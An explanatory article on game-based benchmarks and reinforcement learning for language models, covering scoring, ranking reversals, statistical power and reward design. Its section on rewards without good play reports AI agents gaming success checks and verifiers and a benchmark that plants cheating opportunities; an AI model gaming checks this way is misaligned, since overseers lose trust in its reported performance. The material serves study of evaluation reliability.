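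Guertler and colleagues argue for relative scores because such scores have no clear upper limit. People may soon be unable to write questions hard enough for the best models, but two models can still play each other, and the results can be used to rank them as long as their abilities differ. This is an advantage over a fixed set of puzzles.

Even relative scores have a ceiling if the game is simple enough to play perfectly. With perfect play, tic-tac-toe is always a draw and the first player always wins Connect Four, so two perfect players who take turns starting each score 50% at either game. A match can't separate them, even if they differ in other ways. A rating also can't show by itself whether the best models have improved, because if they all improve together, their ratings may not change.

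*KORGym* is right that another model is a poor opponent for measuring how well a model searches ahead or follows rules. A series of programs with fixed strengths is better, because every model faces the same opponents and the tester can add a stronger program when models beat the strongest one. These programs can't replace other players in tests of negotiation or bluffing, where part of the reasoning is working out what someone else knows and wants. Such tests need a varied group of opponents, some of which stay the same from year to year, and the tester should publish the results of each pairing along with the ratings.

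## Turning play into a score, and how many episodes that takes

*KORGym* scores each episode in one of three ways. In a game with a single goal, such as a maze, the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a game with several parts, the score is the proportion that is correct, such as the proportion of jigsaw pieces in the right place. In games such as 2048, the score is the total points the player earns during play.

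The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models play ten Sokoban boards with four boxes each. Model A solves three boards and places one box on each of the others. Model B solves one board and places three boxes on each of the others. Model A ranks higher if the score counts solved boards, but lower if it counts boxes placed (19 against 31).

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
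|---|---|---|
| Boards solved | 30% | 10% |
| Boxes in place | 48% | 78% |

Partial credit can separate models that would otherwise all score zero, but here it may reward a bad habit, because placing three boxes is much easier for a player who doesn't mind trapping the fourth. It also rewards luck. Laying out a nine-piece jigsaw at random gets one piece right on average, or 11%. On KORGym's jigsaw, GPT-4o scored 8.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.5%, but these results are hard to interpret without a score for random placement.

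Scoring by accumulated points favours long games. In 2048, merging two 512 tiles earns 1,024 points, as much as 256 merges of the smallest tiles, so a few long episodes can dominate the average score. The scoring rule matters even more in training, because the model learns to do whatever earns points.

### GAMEBoT: checking the steps as well as the result

A model can win a game despite reasoning badly, or lose because of one mistake in a game it otherwise played well. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each of eight games into two or three subproblems that a program can answer exactly, and the model has to answer them before each move. For example, in Surround, where two players steer growing lines and try not to crash, the model reports what is in the four neighbouring cells, lists its possible moves, and says whether they lead to a safe path of at least ten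 cells.

The other games are Othello, Pong, checkers, tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Texas hold'em poker and a negotiation over how to divide items. Each pair of the 17 models played 20 matches of every game, and each model went first in half of them. A player that chose its moves at random also took part.

The outcome score is the total reward divided by the largest possible reward. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so a model that wins 60% of its matches and loses the rest scores 0.2. Poker and the negotiation use the games' own rewards. The step score is the average over the subproblems, some of which use plain accuracy and others F1:

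F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that it finds. It suits questions where the answer is usually no. If an Othello player can take a corner on only 10% of turns, a model that always answers "no" when asked whether a corner is available is 90% accurate but gets an F1 of 0.

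The table shows five of the models, all released in 2023 or 2024.

| Model | Outcome, all games | Steps, all games | Outcome, Pong | Steps, Pong | Outcome, poker | Steps, poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.89 | −0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Nemo | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.20 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
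| Gemini-Pro | −0.17 | 0.11 | −0.28 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Random moves | −0.40 | – | −0.53 | – | −0.56 | – |

Across the 17 models, average outcome and step scores correlate at about 0.92. Lin and colleagues conclude that the steps help explain the results. But strong models tend to do well on both, so the correlation doesn't show that a correct step leads to a better move. Comparing each model's moves after right and wrong step answers would test that directly.

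The two scores can disagree within a game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best step score in Pong because it predicted the ball's position accurately, but it kept trying to centre its paddle on the ball. The game skips frames, so exact centring was sometimes impossible, and the paddle wobbled and missed. In poker, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes mistook two pair for a full house and bet all its chips. Such errors explain how a model with a decent step score can lose heavily, but not how Gemini-Pro came third at poker with a step score of 0.10. Either the subproblems miss much of what wins at poker, or there were too few matches for a game with so much luck.

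The breakdown by subproblem is more useful than the average. In Surround, GPT-4o read the neighbouring cells correctly 77% of the time and listed its moves correctly 76% of the time, but its F1 for finding a safe path was 0.10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99%, 99% and 0.22 on the same measures. Accuracy and F1 are different scales, but a gap this large suggests that the models mainly struggled to look ahead rather than to read the board.

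Every model scored close to zero on a few subproblems. One asks for all the "wedges" in Othello, which are gaps on the edge between two of the opponent's discs, and the best F1 was 0.05. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the number of reasoning steps, but a contradiction in the prompt may also contribute. The prompt requires the two discs to be stable, meaning that nobody can ever flip them, yet its example shows discs that the player could flip later.

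A low step score can also reflect the way a model writes. In a later test on Connect Four, DeepSeek-R1 tied 8–8 with o1-preview, although its step score was 0.18 and o1-preview's was 0.85. DeepSeek-R1 kept reconsidering and often failed to state its intermediate answers in the required form. Counting missing answers separately from wrong ones would reveal such cases.

Asking about the steps also changes how a model plays. GPT-4o with the GAMEBoT prompt won 18 of 20 tic-tac-toe matches against a copy of itself that had to reply with just a move. Besides the questions, the prompt contains advice from human strategy guides, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model follows good advice. Even with that help, GPT-4o lost all 20 Connect Four matches against a search program.

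### How KORGym combines its games

A suite also needs a way to combine a maze scored from 0 to 1 with a game of 2048 scored in the thousands. *KORGym* first checks whether any model scored above 1 on a game. If so, it replaces every score x on that game with ln(1 + x), which shrinks the gaps between large scores. It then rescales each score s:

rescaled score = (s − worst model's score) / (best model's score − worst model's score)

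If all models have the same score, each gets 0.5. A model's score for a dimension, such as strategic reasoning, is its average over the games in that dimension.

In the game 2048, the published averages range from 649 points for Doubao-1.5-pro to 2,222 for DeepSeek-R1, with o3-mini at 1,286. Rescaling the raw points to run from 0 to 1 would give o3-mini 0.40, but taking logarithms first gives it 0.56.

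Rescaling can turn a small difference in play into a large difference in score. In the game Numeric Bricks, DeepSeek-R1 solved one of 50 puzzles and none of the other models with published scores solved any, so DeepSeek-R1 received a rescaled score of 1 and the others received 0. As one of ten games in the control dimension, Numeric Bricks added 10 points to DeepSeek-R1's score there and put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66 to 63. If no model had solved a puzzle, they would all have received 0.5, and Gemini would have led 68 to 61.

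The rule for ties also gives points to models that score 0. Every model with published scores got 0 in Spider Solitaire, so each received 0.5, which is worth 10 points in the five-game strategic dimension. If one model scores above 0, all the others lose those 10 points.

#### A new model can reverse an old ranking

The best and worst scores depend on which models take part. Suppose three models play two games, and then model D joins.

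| Model | Game 1 | Game 2 | Rescaled average, without D | Rescaled average, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.40 | 1.00 | – | 0.50 |

Without D, scores in game 2 run from 0.20 to 0.60, so B's lead of 0.20 over A is half the range. With D, they run from 0.20 to 1.00, so the same lead is only a quarter of the range, and A overtakes B overall although neither has played another game.

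Removing some models from KORGym's real scores can change the order of those that remain. On the strategic dimension, recalculated from the 18 models with published results, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads DeepSeek-R1 83.1 to 82.1. Without the two models that scored lowest on one card game, DeepSeek-R1 leads 80.5 to 79.2.

Researchers in other fields have known about such reversals for decades. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) traces the finding to work on decision-making by Belton and Gear in 1983, and *Absolute Ranking* (2024) describes reversals in tests of optimisation algorithms. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, still gives the best model a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. Leaderboards built from votes are also vulnerable to reversals. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), adding ten copies of a well-chosen model moved another model from 19th place to 4th.

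#### Fixed anchors

A tester can avoid the problem by replacing the best and worst models with reference points that don't change:

anchored score = (model's score − random play) / (reference player − random play)

The reference can be a solver or a fixed group of people. If random play scores 0 and a solver scores 1 on both games above, A averages 0.50 and B averages 0.56. Adding other players to the comparison doesn't change these averages.

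Anchors still determine how much each game affects the average. If the solver is far better than any model, that game's scores bunch near zero and hardly change the average. A human anchor depends on who played, and a strong model may score above 1, which is fine as long as the tester doesn't cap scores at 1. Random play is also a poor lower anchor if the models often make illegal moves. In GAMEBoT's checkers matches, the random player outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and five models rarely made a valid move.

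Another option is to count the games on which one model outscores another, instead of counting points. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats each task as a voter that ranks the models. Under pairwise majority, A ranks above B if it does better on more tasks, so adding a model D can't affect that comparison. Mean win rate, the average share of other models that a model beats, does depend on which models are included.

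Mean win rate is harder to exploit, however. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to move a given model to first place. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under a plain average and 12 under pairwise majority. They assume that training on a task makes the model the best at it, which makes cheating look easier than it is. Even so, a suite builder has to choose between a rule that keeps the order of existing models unchanged when new ones are added and a rule that is harder to exploit by training on the test.

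### How uncertain a score is

If a model wins a share p of n separate episodes, the usual 95% interval for its true win rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Such an interval should contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula works badly with small samples. A model that loses all 20 of its games gets an interval from 0% to 0%, even though it might win if it played more. They recommend a Bayesian alternative or the Wilson interval, which is 0% to 16% for the same 20 losses. Common statistics libraries can compute both in one or two lines of code.

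*KORGym* uses 50 instances for each single-turn game and 20 episodes for each multi-turn one. The table gives Wilson intervals for a model that wins half its episodes. The last column gives the smallest gap between two models' true win rates, centred on 50%, that a test would detect 80% of the time.

| Episodes per model | 95% interval around 50% | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30–70% | 40 points |
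| 50 | 37–63% | 27 points |
| 100 | 40–60% | 19 points |
| 385 | 45–55% | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 47–53% | 6 points |

In one of KORGym's multi-turn games, the player places walls to trap a cat. Judging by the scores, o3-mini trapped it in 6 of 20 episodes and DeepSeek-R1 in 4. Rescaling turns this two-episode difference into scores of 1.00 and 0.67. Averaging over ten games reduces the noise from so few episodes by a factor of about three, but rescaling first enlarges that noise in games where the models' scores are close.

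LogicGame's results are similarly uncertain. The percentages Gui and colleagues report are consistent with there being 31 planning problems at each level. At the hardest level, o1-preview scored 32% in Chinese and 23% in English, which would be 10 and 7 problems solved. The confidence intervals are about 19–50% and 11–40%, so these scores give little reason to think the model plans better in Chinese.

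#### Choosing the number in advance

The chance that a test detects a real difference is its power. For two models with true success rates p₁ and p₂, playing different boards, 80% power takes about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

episodes per model. The 7.85 comes from allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the difference. To separate 50% from 60%, n = 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. Separating 50% from 55% takes over 1,500.

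Comparing more models makes it more likely that some will appear to differ by chance. KORGym's 19 language models form 171 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, about nine pairs would appear to differ on a typical game. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for every comparison a tester could have made, including those not reported.

### Giving both models the same boards

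Two models that play the same boards can be compared board by board. Suppose A solves 60 of 100 boards and B solves 50:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 47 | 13 |
| A fails | 3 | 37 |

If each model had played a different set of boards, the 95% interval for A's lead would run from about −4 to 24 points, so a tie would still be plausible. Because they played the same boards, the 84 with matching results cancel out. A won 13 of the other 16, and the interval narrows to between 2 and 18 points.

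Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired comparison wherever possible, because models usually find many of the same questions hard. To plan the comparison, a tester can run both models on a few dozen seeds and measure d, the share of boards that exactly one of them solves. For an expected gap g, the test needs about 7.85 × (d − g²) / g² boards. With d at 0.16 and a gap of 10 points (g = 0.10), that is 118 boards, compared with 385 without pairing. If the models' successes were unrelated, d would be 0.50 here and pairing would save nothing.

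KORGym's fixed seeds allow paired comparisons in single-turn games, but its tables give only averages, so readers can't calculate d. In a multi-turn game, a shared seed guarantees only the same start. Two players of 2048 soon have different boards, and the next random tile may help one and hurt the other. In matches between models, the tester can run each starting position twice, with the models swapping sides.

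### New seeds or repeated runs

A model may solve a board on one run and fail on the next. For n boards with K runs each, Miller divides the variance of the average score into two parts:

variance = (variation between boards + variation between runs / K) / n

More runs per board reduce only the second part. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across boards, the variation between boards is 1/12 and the variation between runs is 1/6. A tester who can afford 1,000 episodes then has these choices:

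| Plan | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 boards, one run each | 1.6 points |
| 250 boards, four runs each | 2.2 points |
| 100 boards, ten runs each | 3.2 points |

New boards are clearly better than repeats of the same boards for estimating how well a model plays the game in general. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, add that even endless repeats leave uncertainty about tasks outside the sample. Likewise, more episodes of KORGym's five strategic games would measure a model's skill at those games more precisely, but five games remain a small sample of strategic reasoning.

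Repeated runs are still the only way to measure consistency. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, two agents succeeded in 70% of further episodes on worlds they had solved the first time, and in 6% on worlds they had failed. The first result usually held up, but nearly a third of the attempts after a success failed.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent solved 34% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 53% at least once in five attempts and only 16% in all five. A model will similarly look much better on a game benchmark that reports the best of several runs than on one that requires a win every time.

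The total score in the coding study varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, depending on the agent, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark to reliably detect a 2-point improvement, and about 36 to detect a 1-point one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) notes that comparisons based on a few runs had proved unreliable years before language-model agents, in deep reinforcement learning, where researchers trained programs on games.

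Setting the temperature to 0 can also make repeated runs less useful. The model may always solve a board it would otherwise solve 60% of the time, and always fail one it would otherwise solve 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this triples the variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

### Turns in one episode are not separate tests

GAMEBoT checks a model's reasoning on every turn, so 20 Othello matches can produce over a thousand answers. But positions in the same match resemble one another, and a model that misreads one is likely to misread the next. If each episode has m turns and the correlation between answers in the same episode is ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

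design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 matches of 60 turns each and a within-match correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the design effect is 18.7, so the 1,200 answers give about as much information as 64 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on mathematics problems that share templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The formula underestimated this increase by 13 to 21%, mainly because the pool of templates was small. Turns in a game may behave differently from variants of a problem, so a tester should estimate ρ from the game's own records.

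The tester can calculate one score per episode and treat the episodes as the data instead of using a formula. That works poorly with very few episodes. When Qiu estimated uncertainty by resampling ten whole templates, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Underestimating uncertainty seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

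### What precision costs

The study of coding agents used 25.6 billion tokens for 60,000 runs, or about 426,000 per run. Long games can use just as many. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the harness resends the whole history, a 30-turn episode sends the model 465,000 tokens in total, and a 60-turn episode sends 1.83 million. Doubling the turns therefore almost quadruples the tokens sent, although providers often charge less for text they have already processed.

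Testers can rarely afford to repeat the most expensive benchmarks. ARC Prize's cheapest run of GPT-6 Astra on 55 games cost $17,000, so ten runs would cost at least $170,000. On a smaller budget, short games give the most precise comparison when all the models play the same large set of new seeds. If the test is meant to measure play in a long game and the tester can afford only 20 episodes, a 10-point difference between two models should count as a tie until more episodes are played.

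## Using the same games for training

Training puts a game environment under much more strain than testing does. A tester may run 50 episodes of a game, while a training run can go through many thousands, and the model will learn any trick that earns points. An RL-ready game needs the following:

- A program resets the game and computes the reward, with no person involved.
- Seeds make it possible to replay an episode that went wrong, and to keep practice boards apart from test boards.
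- Many copies can run at once.
- The difficulty can rise as the model improves.
- A player can't earn the reward without playing well.

To meet the third requirement, Zhang and colleagues built a system called AgentRL. It runs each AgentBench environment in its own container, so that a crash in one doesn't stop the others, and uses a controller to manage thousands of episodes in parallel. Because episodes vary in length, AgentRL trains on whichever ones are ready, so processors that finish early don't have to wait for the slowest.

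*KORGym* lists AgentBench, LogicGame and GameArena as lacking support for reinforcement learning. AgentRL shows that other researchers can add the missing software later. Adding it to GameArena would be harder because every game needs a person, and adding it to LogicGame would be of little use because a model could soon memorise its 304 fixed problems.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward is given only at the end, such as 1 point for solving a Sokoban board. A dense reward also gives points for progress, such as a fraction of a point for each box in place. The sparse reward matches the goal exactly, but a model that plays poorly at first may never receive it.

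This is a serious problem for GRPO, a common training method. GRPO has the model attempt the same board several times and scores each attempt by its reward minus the group's average. If all the attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts per board, a model that succeeds 10% of the time gets both successes and failures on 57% of boards, while a model that succeeds 1% of the time gets both on only 8%.

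In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on the text game TextWorld and varied how often the game rewarded it. They used two training methods, PPO and RLOO. PPO trains a second model to predict how much reward will follow from each point in the game, while RLOO compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 29% of the time.

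| Steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (sparse) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 (densest) | 58% | 55% |

The densest reward beat the sparse one with both methods, but the middle setting gave PPO no improvement. That result has no obvious explanation, so some of these differences may be noise.

The effect was clearer in a programming task, where the model had to fix faulty software. A reward for passing every test raised success only from 4% to 4.2%, while a reward proportional to the share of tests passed raised it to 22%. Rewards based on another language model's tests raised it to 7.2% and 9.3%.

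#### Credit for individual moves

Even with a sparse reward, PPO can give different credit to different moves. Its predictor estimates a value V for each position, and the basic signal for a move is

δ = reward + γ × V(after) − V(before)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose a Sokoban position is worth 0.6 and the model pushes a box into a corner, which lowers the value to 0.1. With γ at 0.95, δ is 0 + 0.095 − 0.6, or about −0.5. The bad push gets the blame immediately, although the episode may continue for another 20 moves. Basic GRPO gives every move in an episode the same credit, including the good moves before the mistake.

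In TextWorld games with two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution, PPO raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate from 15% to 88%. RLOO reached 51% and GRPO only 18%. PPO's finer credit assignment may explain part of its lead, though the methods differ in other ways. Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend PPO and GRPO over RLOO, but GRPO did worse than RLOO in three of their four TextWorld comparisons.

### Rewards without good play

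Researchers often add a small reward for answering in the right format, because the verifier can only score answers it can extract. In Reasoning Gym's training runs, a correct answer earned 1 point and correct formatting earned 0.2. The total reward jumped at the start as the model learned the format, so Stojanovski and colleagues left the format reward out of their test scores. If a reward curve includes it, gains in formatting could look like better reasoning.

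In later slides on *LMGAME-BENCH*, the researchers describe a small reward penalty for each action, which discourages wandering. If a player can lose the game on purpose, too large a penalty would make a quick loss worth more than a long attempt to win.

Some rewards have loopholes that nobody has noticed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent trained to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent was not a language model, but its training reward was based on a language model's judgement of its progress. It learned to pass the success check while its character was hallucinating, a state in which NetHack displays creatures as other creatures. The check looked for the Oracle's symbol next to the player, so it reported success when another creature was displayed with that symbol, even though the agent had skipped the dungeon. Checking the creature's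 true identity instead of its symbol would close this loophole. Earlier algorithms had never found it, so a reward that has worked for weak players may still fail with stronger ones.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measures such cheating by planting opportunities for it in TextArena's games. Thirteen single-player environments leave the solution in a file the model can open, and five contain a deliberate bug. In two-player games, the model can read or alter its opponent's prompt. A program records whether the model takes the opportunity, so nobody has to infer cheating from a suspiciously high score.

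A verifier can also accept an answer produced without the intended reasoning. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models learn to exploit unstated assumptions in how a verifier defines correctness. For instance, if a game requires a general rule but the verifier checks it only against the examples shown, a model could pass by listing those examples. Testing the rule on hidden examples would prevent this.

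### Raising the difficulty during training

A curriculum starts with easy problems and makes them harder as the model improves. Stojanovski and colleagues tested one on spelling words backwards, using Qwen2.5-3B and GRPO. One copy of the model began with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever its performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. The other trained on all lengths from the start. The copy with the curriculum learned faster and scored higher at the end, even on the longest words. The test covered only one simple task, not a game that requires planning.

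*RLVE* applies the idea to 400 environments, mostly single-turn puzzles and algorithm problems. Each environment starts at difficulty 0. When the model has tried enough problems at the current top level and solved at least 90% of them, the environment adds a harder level. Once the range of levels is wide enough, it also drops the easiest level each time it adds a new one.

The researchers compared this rule with fixed difficulty ranges on sorting and multiplication tasks. With only levels 0 and 1, the model mastered every problem and had nothing left to learn from. With levels 0 to 20 or 0 to 100, training was inefficient because too many problems were at the wrong difficulty. Across 256 environments, the highest level reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12, so no single fixed range would have suited them all.

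Training on easy games can also prepare a model for harder ones. In TextWorld, Wang and Ammanabrolu trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on games with eight rooms and three objects, then tested it on games with the same number of rooms but twelve objects. It won 51% of them, up from 3% before training and equal to a model trained on the harder games. But it won only 21% of games with longer, eight-step solutions, compared with 59% for a model trained directly on those.

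### Does practice at games help with other tasks?

Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Reasoning Gym's games category and tested it on other categories. Scores rose 21.8 points in algebra (from 23.8% to 45.6%), 13.1 in cognition, 6.0 in geometry and 2.7 in graphs, but fell 2.2 points on a set of pattern puzzles. The researchers suggest that skill at satisfying constraints carried over from the games.

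But the model had learned little about games. Its reward on them stopped rising early, and in a related experiment, training on some games raised its score on a held-out game from 0 to only 3.3%, which would be five correct answers in 150. The large gain in algebra despite little progress in games suggests that the model learned something more general, such as finishing its working or stating its answer properly. Training a copy of the model on the format reward alone would help to test this.

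A second experiment used Reasoning Gym's mathematics tasks instead of games, and tested the models on two outside benchmarks.

| Model | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K (school word problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.5 → 58.2 | 76.2 → 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.1 → 46.2 | 77.1 → 77.6 |

Only Qwen's gain of 9.7 points on MATH is clearly larger than the margin of error. If the training taught mathematics that any model could use, Llama should have gained more than 1.1 points, especially since it trained longer.

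#### Sokoban and Tetris

*LMGAME-BENCH* provides a cleaner test because it trains each model on one small game. The researchers used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on either 6×6 Sokoban boards or a 4×4 version of Tetris with two simple kinds of piece. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8×8 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
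| Tetris, one kind of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two kinds of piece | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocks World, described in prose | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocks World, two-dimensional layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Web shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database coding (BIRD) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban nearly doubled the model's score on the easier Tetris game and more than tripled its score on the two-dimensional version of Blocks World. The paper attributes these gains to spatial reasoning and planning. However, the score on the prose version of Blocks World hardly changed. Better planning of how to restack blocks should have raised scores on both versions, so the model may have improved mainly at reading symbolic layouts.

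Neither game helped with mathematics, and both made the model worse at database coding. The model had little room to improve on the mathematics benchmark, GSM8K, where it already scored 89.5%. It had plenty of room on the database coding benchmark, BIRD, so the decline on BIRD is the clearest failure of transfer in this experiment.

The researchers also checked whether the model had merely learned a format. Asking the model to put its reasoning between special markers changed scores considerably even before training. The trained model still beat the untrained one under both formats on tests such as two-dimensional Blocks World, so format can't explain all of the improvement. Training on a mix of Sokoban and GSM8K problems improved the model on all the tasks, but by less than training on a single source.

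#### AgentBench's environments

Zhang and colleagues trained models on the five environments of AgentBench-FC. Training raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score from 37.2% to 70.4%, and its score on household tasks from 32.1% to 94.5%. Even the 3-billion-parameter version averaged 60.0%, compared with 52.2% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 was only prompted, so the comparison shows how much training on a benchmark helps, not that the small model is a better agent in general.

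They also trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-14B on single environments. The "None" row gives the untrained model's scores, in percent.

| Trained on | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 48.4 | 35.3 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| Household | 89.7 | 49.7 | 22.3 | 33.7 | 15.9 |
| Database | 0.2 | 73.9 | 26.2 | 43.1 | 16.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 4.6 | 57.6 | 72.2 | 40.3 | 19.5 |
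| Operating system | 5.7 | 58.2 | 25.3 | 39.8 | 22.0 |
| Web shopping | 0.0 | 57.9 | 30.7 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| All five | 91.5 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 43.6 | 58.5 |

Every copy trained on a different environment got worse at the household tasks, and the one trained on web shopping could no longer do any of them. But all the copies improved at the operating-system tasks, and training on those tasks directly worked no better than training on the database tasks. A shared skill, such as writing valid function calls, could explain this.

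Training on all five environments avoided the damage and nearly matched the best specialist on each. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the credit for moves separately within each task to stop tasks with larger or more variable rewards from dominating. On BFCL-v3, a test of function calls outside the training environments, the 32B model improved only from 59.9% to 61.4%.

#### More environments

*RLVE* tested the value of variety in a controlled comparison. The researchers trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, then tested them on 50 others. All four did better on the unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. A single generator can supply unlimited problems, but they all exercise much the same skills.

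The researchers then trained ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that had stopped improving on its original data, on all 400 environments. Its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, code and logic rose by 3.37 points after about 1,100 hours of processor time, compared with 0.49 points after 3,600 hours of further training on the original data. The comparison is good evidence that new kinds of problems can help a model that has stopped improving. It doesn't isolate the benefit of adaptive difficulty, because the problems changed as well.

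*KORGym* also concludes that appropriate reinforcement learning makes models stronger and more balanced. Its evidence is the performance of Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, which ByteDance had already trained elsewhere. A controlled test would train a model on some of KORGym's games and compare it with a copy not trained on them.

### Fixed opponents and self-play

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) trained models on three two-player games from TextArena: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation. The same model played both sides, so its opponent improved whenever it did. The reward came only at the end of each game and was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

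The two sides can have unequal chances, so *SPIRAL* keeps a running average of the reward, b, for each side of each game:

b ← αb + (1 − α) × reward

credit = reward − b

Here α controls how slowly the average changes. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.3 and the second −0.3, a draw counts as −0.3 for the first and +0.3 for the second. Without this correction, the model's replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

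The table gives average percentage scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
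| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three models that gained most were base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. Part of their gain may therefore come from learning to reason in writing and finish with a clear answer. On six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard instruction-trained version of Qwen averaged 57.6% without game training, close to the game-trained model's 59.5%. The *LMGAME-BENCH* slides also note that *SPIRAL*'s starting scores for the DeepSeek model on two mathematics tests are lower than DeepSeek's own, which could account for the model's small gain.

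The paper argues that the three games teach complementary skills, but training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, and adding the other two games raised it only 1.1 points more. The additional games made a bigger difference to how well the model played, with the model trained on all three averaging 59.5%, compared with 52.9% for the best model trained on one game.

#### Can a model exploit its opponent?

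*KORGym* argues that opponents make games less suitable for training because a model can learn "hacked strategies". For example, against a poker program that folds too often, constant bluffing wins the most chips but teaches the model little about poker. In self-play, the model's opponent is a copy of itself that can learn to call those bluffs, so constant bluffing no longer works.

*SPIRAL* also tested training against fixed opponents. Training against random moves failed, while training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite or a Mistral model helped at first and then levelled off. The model trained against Flash-Lite went from winning 0% of its games at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, the model always won 51% or 52% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

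The paper interprets the first pattern as exploitation and the second as continued learning. Win rates can't establish either interpretation, because a model that is really getting better at a game will also win more often against a fixed opponent, and a model that has stopped learning will still win about half its games against itself. Fixed-opponent training also produced smaller gains than self-play on other games and reasoning tests, which is stronger evidence for self-play.

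*KORGym*'s criticism is fair for a single fixed opponent, but two of its own games have the same weakness. One requires the model to identify and exploit patterns in its opponents' behaviour, and the other has an opponent that always follows a fixed rule. Games without opponents can also have loopholes, as the NetHack agent showed.

Self-play carries two risks. The two copies of the model may learn habits that work only with each other, or they may cycle through strategies, with each new one beating the last but losing to an older one. Training against a mixture of old versions and different models should reduce both risks. The test should then include opponents that were not used in training.

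### Gains that depend on the number of turns

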